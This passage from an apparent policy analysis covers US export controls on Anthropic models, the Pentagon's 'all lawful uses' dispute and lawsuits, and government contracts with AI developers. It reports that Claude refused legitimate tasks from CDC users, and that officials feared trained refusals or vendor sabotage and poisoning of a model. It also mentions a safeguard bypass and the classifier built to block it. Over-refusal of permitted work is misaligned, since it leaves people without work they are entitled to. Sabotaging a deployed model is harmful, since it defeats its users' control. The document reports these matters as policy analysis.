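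The outside evidence on the bypass favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. However, Anthropic had given Moussouris the report, and Anthropic itself had made the comparison with other models. The government published no technical evidence that could be used to check either side's claims.

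Officials may have worried less about what this bypass had exposed than about what a later one might expose. One official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a way to defeat such safeguards broadly. That concern is a reasonable argument for caution, but it would have applied equally on 9 June, when the government allowed the release.

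It is fairly well established that Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 on the day, because its own source describes the company arguing that the finding was minor. It is less clear whether Anthropic also refused to repair the bypass. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model.

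### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Lutnick sent the second letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites unnamed people who said that Brown had met Lutnick during the talks and that Amodei's hands-off role reduced friction. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

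The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, since they could vet a list of named organisations but not the general public.

The list also went further than export law normally does, because it involved government approval of American customers. On its face, the first letter restricted only foreign nationals, so Anthropic needed no licence to serve an organisation whose users were all American. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a group of US organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic described them as operating and defending critical infrastructure.

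On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic no longer legally needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners at home and abroad, but it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on doing so.

### What Anthropic undertook

Anthropic published four commitments to the government on 30 June:

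1. It would give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They could test the models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
2. It would investigate significant bypasses and misuse quickly, notify the government and share new safeguards for testing. It would also send the government its threat reports before publishing them, and join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under the 2 June executive order.
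3. It would create teams to work on shared government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
4. It would work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard.

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had also trained a new classifier, an automated filter on requests and answers. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic said that CAISI had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

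Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If the scale had existed on 12 June, the two sides would at least have been arguing over the same measurements.

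Only some of this is documented as a condition of release. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the order, but *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) gives a similar account of the letter and adds that the department had also reassessed the risk of diversion.

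Officials probably also insisted on the new classifier, since Anthropic trained it in close cooperation with them and CAISI tested it before the controls ended. This is an inference, because Wingrove and Metz could not establish what the government required of Anthropic. Early access to future models fits easily under "protocols and standards" for releases. The computing power and research teams are harder to connect with the letter, and Anthropic may have offered them to improve a bad relationship.

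### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers that is built on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June, Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to vacate the order, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party. When asked about the case, it said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

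Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covered cloud access to an AI model, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. Legion further argued that the models counted as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from restriction in a separate economic sanctions law.

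Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers at Spencer Fane. No ruling on its claims is known. When the government lifted the order, it removed the harm Legion was suing over and the most immediate chance for a court to decide whether remote use can be an export.

### The order and the settlement under the five tests

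The order and the settlement that ended it score differently on the five tests of publication, enforcement, review, generality and exchange.

The government did not publish the order when it issued it. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review. Lutnick announced the withdrawal by posting its central sentences on X, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed, according to Spencer Fane, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has broken one.

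The government could prosecute Anthropic for ignoring the order, and it can reimpose controls if it thinks Anthropic has broken its commitments, but Anthropic got no comparable protection. Spencer Fane pointed out that the letter of 30 June contains no criteria for reimposing a licence and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

A court could at least have been asked to rule on the order, as Legion showed. The settlement would be harder to challenge because it takes nothing away from customers and Anthropic agreed to it.

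Both fail on generality. Lutnick's letters applied to one company, although Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 could find the same flaws. An official told Axios that any model at the Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. That would be a general rule if the government published it and explained how to measure the level. Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department could do this by placing such models in a temporary export category with stated technical thresholds. The R Street Institute objected in *The Fable Fiasco* that the order amounted to the mandatory preclearance that President Trump had ruled out in his executive order ten days earlier.

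The settlement is an informal arrangement because it was an exchange. Anthropic promised to cooperate on this and future releases, and in return the government let it sell a product that had been on the market for three days before the order. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

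## Military contract terms and the Anthropic lawsuits

A government can also impose a national security condition as a customer, by writing into the contract how it must be free to use a product. A supplier that wants the sale accepts the term. Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September.

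The lawsuits made public a negotiation that would otherwise have stayed private. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest account in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing on emails, memoranda and sworn statements. Neither side disputed most of the facts she set out, so they are more reliable than the press accounts of the GPT‑5.6 talks.

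### What an "all lawful uses" clause changes

An "all lawful uses" clause overrides the supplier's usage policy, the list of things its customers agree not to do with a model.

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow certain values, it runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and it has a usage policy. National security customers have used a separate version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Claude Gov's monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and it can't interrupt the model. The policy for military users was also looser. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

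Judge Lin found that these last two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. She reasoned that the clause would have released the Pentagon from a promise without changing how the model already on its systems behaved. The appeals court in Washington saw a closer connection between Anthropic's contracts and its training, and this became one of the main differences between the two rulings.

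### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues from command authority that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how to fight, within the law. A supplier that forbids some lawful operations gets a say in those decisions that no voter or legislator gave it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that its leaders had explained at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That procedure would be hard to defend if a missile were on its way. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits.

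The Pentagon also argued that it could not rely on a product whose maker disagreed with some of its uses. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, described this problem in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* as operational uncertainty, which arises when the vendor of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. His point applies even if the vendor is not malicious, because a commander needs to know beforehand whether a system will work.

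Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI had changed what surveillance a government could do in ways that existing law did not address. A user might also collect more information about Americans than intended. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but the objection to surveillance would last until the law changed, because Anthropic objected to using "lawful" as the test.

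The Pentagon can fairly argue that Congress, not a contractor, should update surveillance law. But a company is normally free to decide what it sells, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked. An ordinary disagreement over terms could therefore have ended with Anthropic losing the contract.

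### From negotiation to designation

Before the dispute, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were in place throughout.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. Amodei and Michael began exchanging draft contract language in December. On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which left Michael less room to compromise.

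A military operation overseas then added to the mistrust. Anthropic filed media reports identifying it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor on the use of Claude, and Michael took the comment as questioning whether the use was proper. The record doesn't establish whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

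Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed statement by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

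Judge Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger. But they could both make sense if the Pentagon valued Claude and saw Anthropic's limits as the danger, since it would then have had a reason to force Anthropic to remove them. The threat to use the Act is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's later claim that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its own model, since a company working under compulsion would have more reason to do that. Hegseth never carried out that threat, so no court decided whether the Act gave him this power.

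Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

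A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also wrote that nobody doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sold food to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

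The formal documents followed. Michael's four-page risk memorandum was dated 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Michael emailed Amodei that morning about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March.

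### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. A challenge to a designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, has no such requirement, so Anthropic challenged that designation in California, along with the 27 February announcements.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
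|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice in the statute | Advance notice, unless national security is urgent |
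| Less intrusive measures | The secretary must find that none are reasonably available | The agency head must find that none are reasonably available |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The two courts also differed on whether to suspend the government's actions while the cases continued. Judge Lin suspended the actions before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military AI purchases during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could still use it elsewhere in government.

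### Judge Lin's ruling

Michael claimed in his memorandum that Anthropic met the definition in § 3252 because its contract terms would give it an "operational veto". Judge Lin rejected this argument because she read the statute as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

Michael's main technical claim in the memorandum, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, also failed. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A new version must replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first. The government offered nothing to rebut this and argued instead, more narrowly, that Anthropic might poison a future version. Judge Lin replied that many software vendors could attempt something similar.

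She also found procedural failures. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measures were available, but the record contained no discussion of any. Pentagon regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating with the company he was assessing.

The First Amendment claim required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

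In his post, Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum was better evidence of motive because it was the government's formal justification. It cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen. Judge Lin also noted that the Pentagon had worked under the usage limits for two years, and that Hegseth threatened a designation only after the dispute became public.

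The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. That might explain a decision to stop buying Claude, but not why agencies with no military role had to stop using it or why contractors had to cut commercial ties unrelated to defence. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on retaliation, and also on due process because the company had no chance to respond beforehand. She rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

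### The D.C. Circuit and the word "manipulate"

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under § 4713.

Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that it required a bad motive. Katsas disagreed because the word appears both in the list of things a supplier might do and in the list of effects on the product, and does not always imply bad intent, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In his view, Anthropic was manipulating how Claude worked by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks. He called this a "certainty" rather than a risk, while accepting that the company had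 "noble intentions", RedState reported.

The majority connected this training to the contract dispute. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis critical of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

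This is compatible with Judge Lin's finding that the limits were purely contractual, because she was describing the model then in use, while Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic might build into the next one. But the evidence that Claude would fail in combat was weak. The majority cited Claude's past refusals of tasks from government users. The refusals Judge Lin described occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. They show that trained limits can obstruct legitimate work, but they are weak evidence about Claude Gov.

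Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the Act to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

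The majority has the stronger argument on the wording alone. The 2018 Act covers "any person" where the older law covers "an adversary", and one of the acts it lists, extracting data, doesn't mention malice. But the majority's reading also covers a lot of normal engineering, because any developer that trains its model to refuse harmful requests is manipulating it in this sense. Law & Crime reported that at the oral argument in May, Katsas himself gave the example of training a model not to produce child pornography or nuclear weapons. He approved of such limits but said they still left the government worried that the model might not work as the government wanted.

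The Act's other requirements could have limited the effect of this broad definition, because an agency head must find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic argued that ordinary procurement tools would have been enough. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority quickly dismissed this argument, so Henderson's warning is not just theoretical.

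### Whether the rulings conflict

The rulings are compatible on the statutes because the two laws are worded differently, but they are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had motivated the government, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Judge Lin considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which a failed contract negotiation does not explain well. The D.C. Circuit considered only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. But the Pentagon's reasons in that case also came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). If this was the memorandum that complained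 about Anthropic's conduct in the press, the majority's finding that speech played no causal role is hard to accept.

The D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice and a later chance to respond satisfied due process. It accepted that the Pentagon's need was urgent, noting that war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Judge Lin had seen no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, because the Pentagon controlled when it would deploy any new model.

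On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in Law360 that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Full courts rarely grant such petitions, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that this one would probably succeed, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. The dissent and the California decision also help Anthropic. For now, the § 4713 designation remains in force.

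### The NSA's reported use of Mythos

Judge Lin's order cited news reports from around mid-April that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. NASA is a civilian agency, and the March injunction had lifted the President's ban. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, where the § 4713 designation still applied. The 180-day removal period might explain why the NSA kept an older Claude model for a while, but Anthropic announced Mythos in April, a month after the removal order.

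The government gave Judge Lin no evidence of why it would collaborate on Mythos with a company it considered an intolerable risk. A reasonable explanation is that the NSA wanted to find software flaws, where a refusal by the model would be an inconvenience and not a battlefield failure. That would still weaken the Pentagon's legal position, because if it could safely use an Anthropic model for one purpose and avoid it for others, it had a less intrusive option than removing the company's products from all its systems. The reports of the NSA's access come from the press, and neither the terms of that access nor any exemption from the ban is public.

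### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth's January instruction applied to any contract through which the Pentagon bought AI services, including any with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. He was trying to win a negotiation at the time, and the lack of complaints does not show what those companies had signed.

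More is known about OpenAI. It announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, according to an article in The Information that the government filed in court. The article quoted an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so the memo is weak evidence about the terms, but it does suggest that OpenAI and the Pentagon had presented the deal as including some technical protection. A developer might then accept all lawful uses in the contract and still rely on safeguards in the system. Under the D.C. Circuit's later reasoning, though, those safeguards could count as manipulation if the Pentagon came to object to them.

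Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their employers were willing to sell to the Pentagon, but not everyone who built the models agreed with its terms.

Civilian officials withdrew access to Anthropic's models. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, had agreed in August 2025 to offer Claude to all three branches of government, but it suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform after the President's post. The order targeted Anthropic as a supplier, so it would have applied even to agencies that had no use for the two forbidden applications.

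### What the refusal cost

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. These figures come from Anthropic's own declarations, but Judge Lin noted that the government had not rebutted them.

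The actual loss was probably much smaller than the estimate, which assumed that every measure would take full effect. The government pointed to reports of Anthropic's growth in April and June. Judge Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. They still suggest that Anthropic could survive the narrower exclusion that remains, though a supplier more dependent on military sales might not.

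Much of the continuing burden falls on Anthropic's customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, contractors whose contracts contain the standard federal clauses on supply chain exclusions may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. A company with a small Pentagon contract may find it easier to drop Claude than to prove that it keeps its Pentagon work separate from its other work. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warned of growing uncertainty for contractors.

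Other suppliers also have reason to be cautious. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggested that the government could use the Act against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether the Act might apply to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill.

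A developer that wants to keep limits on military use now has to weigh how openly to state them. All the leading developers can change a model's behaviour through training, but the Pentagon doubted Anthropic in particular because it refused to sign and publicly explained why. A rival with the same reservations would run less risk of designation if it accepted the clause and kept quiet, even though the Pentagon would then know less about how its model might behave.

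## Contracts, public resources and ownership stakes

The Pentagon contract behind the Anthropic dispute was worth at most $200 million, yet Anthropic estimated that the government's measures against it could cost billions. A developer's dependence on the state therefore can't be read off the size of its contracts. Governments support developers in four main ways:

- they buy AI products;
- they provide public resources such as land, power, permits and data;
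- they make investment cheaper through tax credits, loans or guarantees;
- they take equity, a share in the ownership of the company.

In the United States, government purchases from frontier developers are well documented, but the sums spent are not. No federal loan guarantee to a frontier developer is known. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a stake in the company, but neither side had announced a deal by late November 2026.

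### The Pentagon awards

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025. Each had a ceiling of $200 million and a two-year term (Bowden, 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*).

A ceiling is the most the government may spend, not what it has agreed to pay. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) explained that the four companies would compete for task orders, the individual jobs that the Pentagon pays for. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, about 1% of the ceiling, according to its contract notice. It is unclear how much the four companies received after that.

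Even the full amount, $100 million a year over two years, would have been small for most of them. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached $20 billion in 2025, according to Warren (2026), a letter from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren to Sam Altman. Each year of the contract would have supplied about 0.5% of that. The share would be far smaller for Google and larger for xAI, which had much less revenue than either.

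Threatening to withhold $100 million a year gives officials little leverage over a company as large as OpenAI. The pressure on Anthropic came from measures that went beyond its contract.

The awards offered the companies information as well as money. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract papers, which the outlet obtained by suing the government. All four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models and advise it on its AI strategy. In return, they could receive datasets for testing models on military tasks and briefings on operations and threats. They could also receive the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, which would give them an advantage over rivals that didn't know what it intended to buy.

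The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest because the companies would be judging their own products. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that nobody else knows as much about unreleased models, which justifies asking the companies but not relying on their answers alone.

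An amendment dated 27 February 2026 provided for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands. On-site engineers make a product more useful and also harder to replace. The Intercept sued OpenAI over copyright in 2024, but its report quotes the contracts directly.

CDAO made the awards under its own purchasing authority rather than opening them to every developer on published terms, and its announcement gave no selection criteria. The group of suppliers later grew, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had deals with seven companies for its classified networks. Associated Press' *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026) named Reflection, a young AI company, as the seventh. Anthropic was not among them. With that many suppliers, the Pentagon can do without any one of them, which strengthens its negotiating position.

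### Near-free licences for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies got AI models for almost nothing under agreements that the General Services Administration (GSA) announced in August and September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1, Google 47 cents per agency and xAI 42 cents. That July, xAI had joined the GSA schedule, a catalogue from which any federal agency can buy (Fortune, 2025).

At these prices the companies were subsidising the government. They paid for the computing power and got federal employees used to their products, presumably hoping agencies would later renew at a normal price. An agency that has built its procedures around one model may find it expensive to switch, which would give the developer some leverage over it.

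So far there is little sign of this. Agencies had been able to buy Claude cheaply for about six months when the GSA suspended it, soon after President Trump's post in February 2026. They either had not become very dependent on Claude or could turn to the other cheap models.

The licences do better than the Pentagon awards on publication and generality, because the GSA announced the prices and several competitors got similar terms. But a small developer may not be able to afford to serve a large part of the federal workforce for a dollar, so the competition was mostly among companies that could absorb the losses.

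### Land, power, permits and data

Data centres need sites, electricity and permits, and the federal government has some control over all three. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for large data centre projects. A project could qualify if its sponsor committed at least $500 million or if the project added more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The next day the Energy Department named four of its own sites for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It planned to invite proposals from private companies.

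Any company that meets the thresholds can apply, so on paper this is closer to a general rule than to an informal arrangement. It is less general than that suggests, because few companies can spend $500 million on one project and the order also lets several cabinet secretaries designate projects that do not meet the thresholds.

Federal land seems to have mattered little to OpenAI's early expansion. In October 2025, the company had six sites under way for Stargate, its data centre programme, in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to a letter from its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, to the White House science office (Lehane 2025). None of the four Energy Department sites is in those states.

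OpenAI was more worried about electricity. Lehane wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. He proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, ten times OpenAI's whole Stargate commitment. He also asked for shorter reviews under the clean air and clean water laws, and for faster environmental reviews of AI projects on federal land.

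Most of these requests would help any company that builds data centres or power plants, but a general rule can still suit one company more than others. A large new data centre often has to wait to connect until the grid can supply it at peak demand. Lehane wanted the regulator to let a data centre connect earlier if it agreed to cut its consumption whenever the grid ran short, and he wrote that OpenAI designed its data centres to do this. A rival could use the same rule, but might first have to change its equipment or its contracts with customers.

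His letter shows what OpenAI wanted, but not whether OpenAI received it. A week earlier, the Energy Department had proposed standard rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid, so on that point OpenAI was supporting a policy that officials already favoured.

Government data is also a public resource. OpenAI asked the White House for "vital data", according to a letter from Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, could provide some of it. The programme aims to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific datasets into one platform for AI research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

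For a developer, the datasets could be worth more than a contract, because some of them come from experiments that no private company could repeat. Their value depends on whether the developer can use them to train the models it sells. If it can, the government is giving preferential access to a public asset. If the data must stay inside the laboratories' systems, the arrangement is closer to an ordinary research partnership. The announcement of the agreements did not settle which applies.

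### The "backstop" episode

Lehane also asked the White House to work with Congress to expand the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a 35% tax credit meant to bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the United States. He wanted it to cover AI servers, AI data centres and parts for the electricity grid. For a $10 billion data centre whose full cost qualified, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion. OpenAI's competitors could claim it too, so it would be a large subsidy to the whole industry.

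Nine days later, on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, went further in a Wall Street Journal interview. She spoke of paying for chips with help from "banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" sources, as Tom's Hardware reported. She mentioned a "backstop", a guarantee that would allow the financing to happen. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", according to Warren. Under such a guarantee, the government would repay the lenders if the borrower could not, so the lenders would accept a lower interest rate.

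OpenAI and the administration both rejected the idea of a government backstop within two days. Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). Altman wrote on 6 November that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised that there would be no federal bailout for AI. On 7 November unnamed officials said that a backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Altman repeated the request for a wider tax credit the same day (Business Day, 2025).

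Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter, in which Lehane proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of equipment such as transformers and cables. Warren told the White House that OpenAI had sought guarantees or grants that could prop up its own data centre investments. That overstates the October request, since OpenAI would have benefited only indirectly, by getting equipment sooner or more cheaply. An earlier letter, from March 2025, is better evidence for her claim, because in it OpenAI asked for tax credits, loans and other support for companies "building AI infrastructure", which include OpenAI itself.

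The administration's denial was also limited, since Sacks ruled out rescuing a company that fails but not helping a healthy one to build. The July executive order on permits had directed the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative for large data centre projects, which could include loans and loan guarantees.

### How a guarantee could arise without a promise

An implicit guarantee is a belief among lenders and investors that the state would rescue a firm, though no law promises it. The belief is worth money to the firm even when lenders are far from certain of a rescue.

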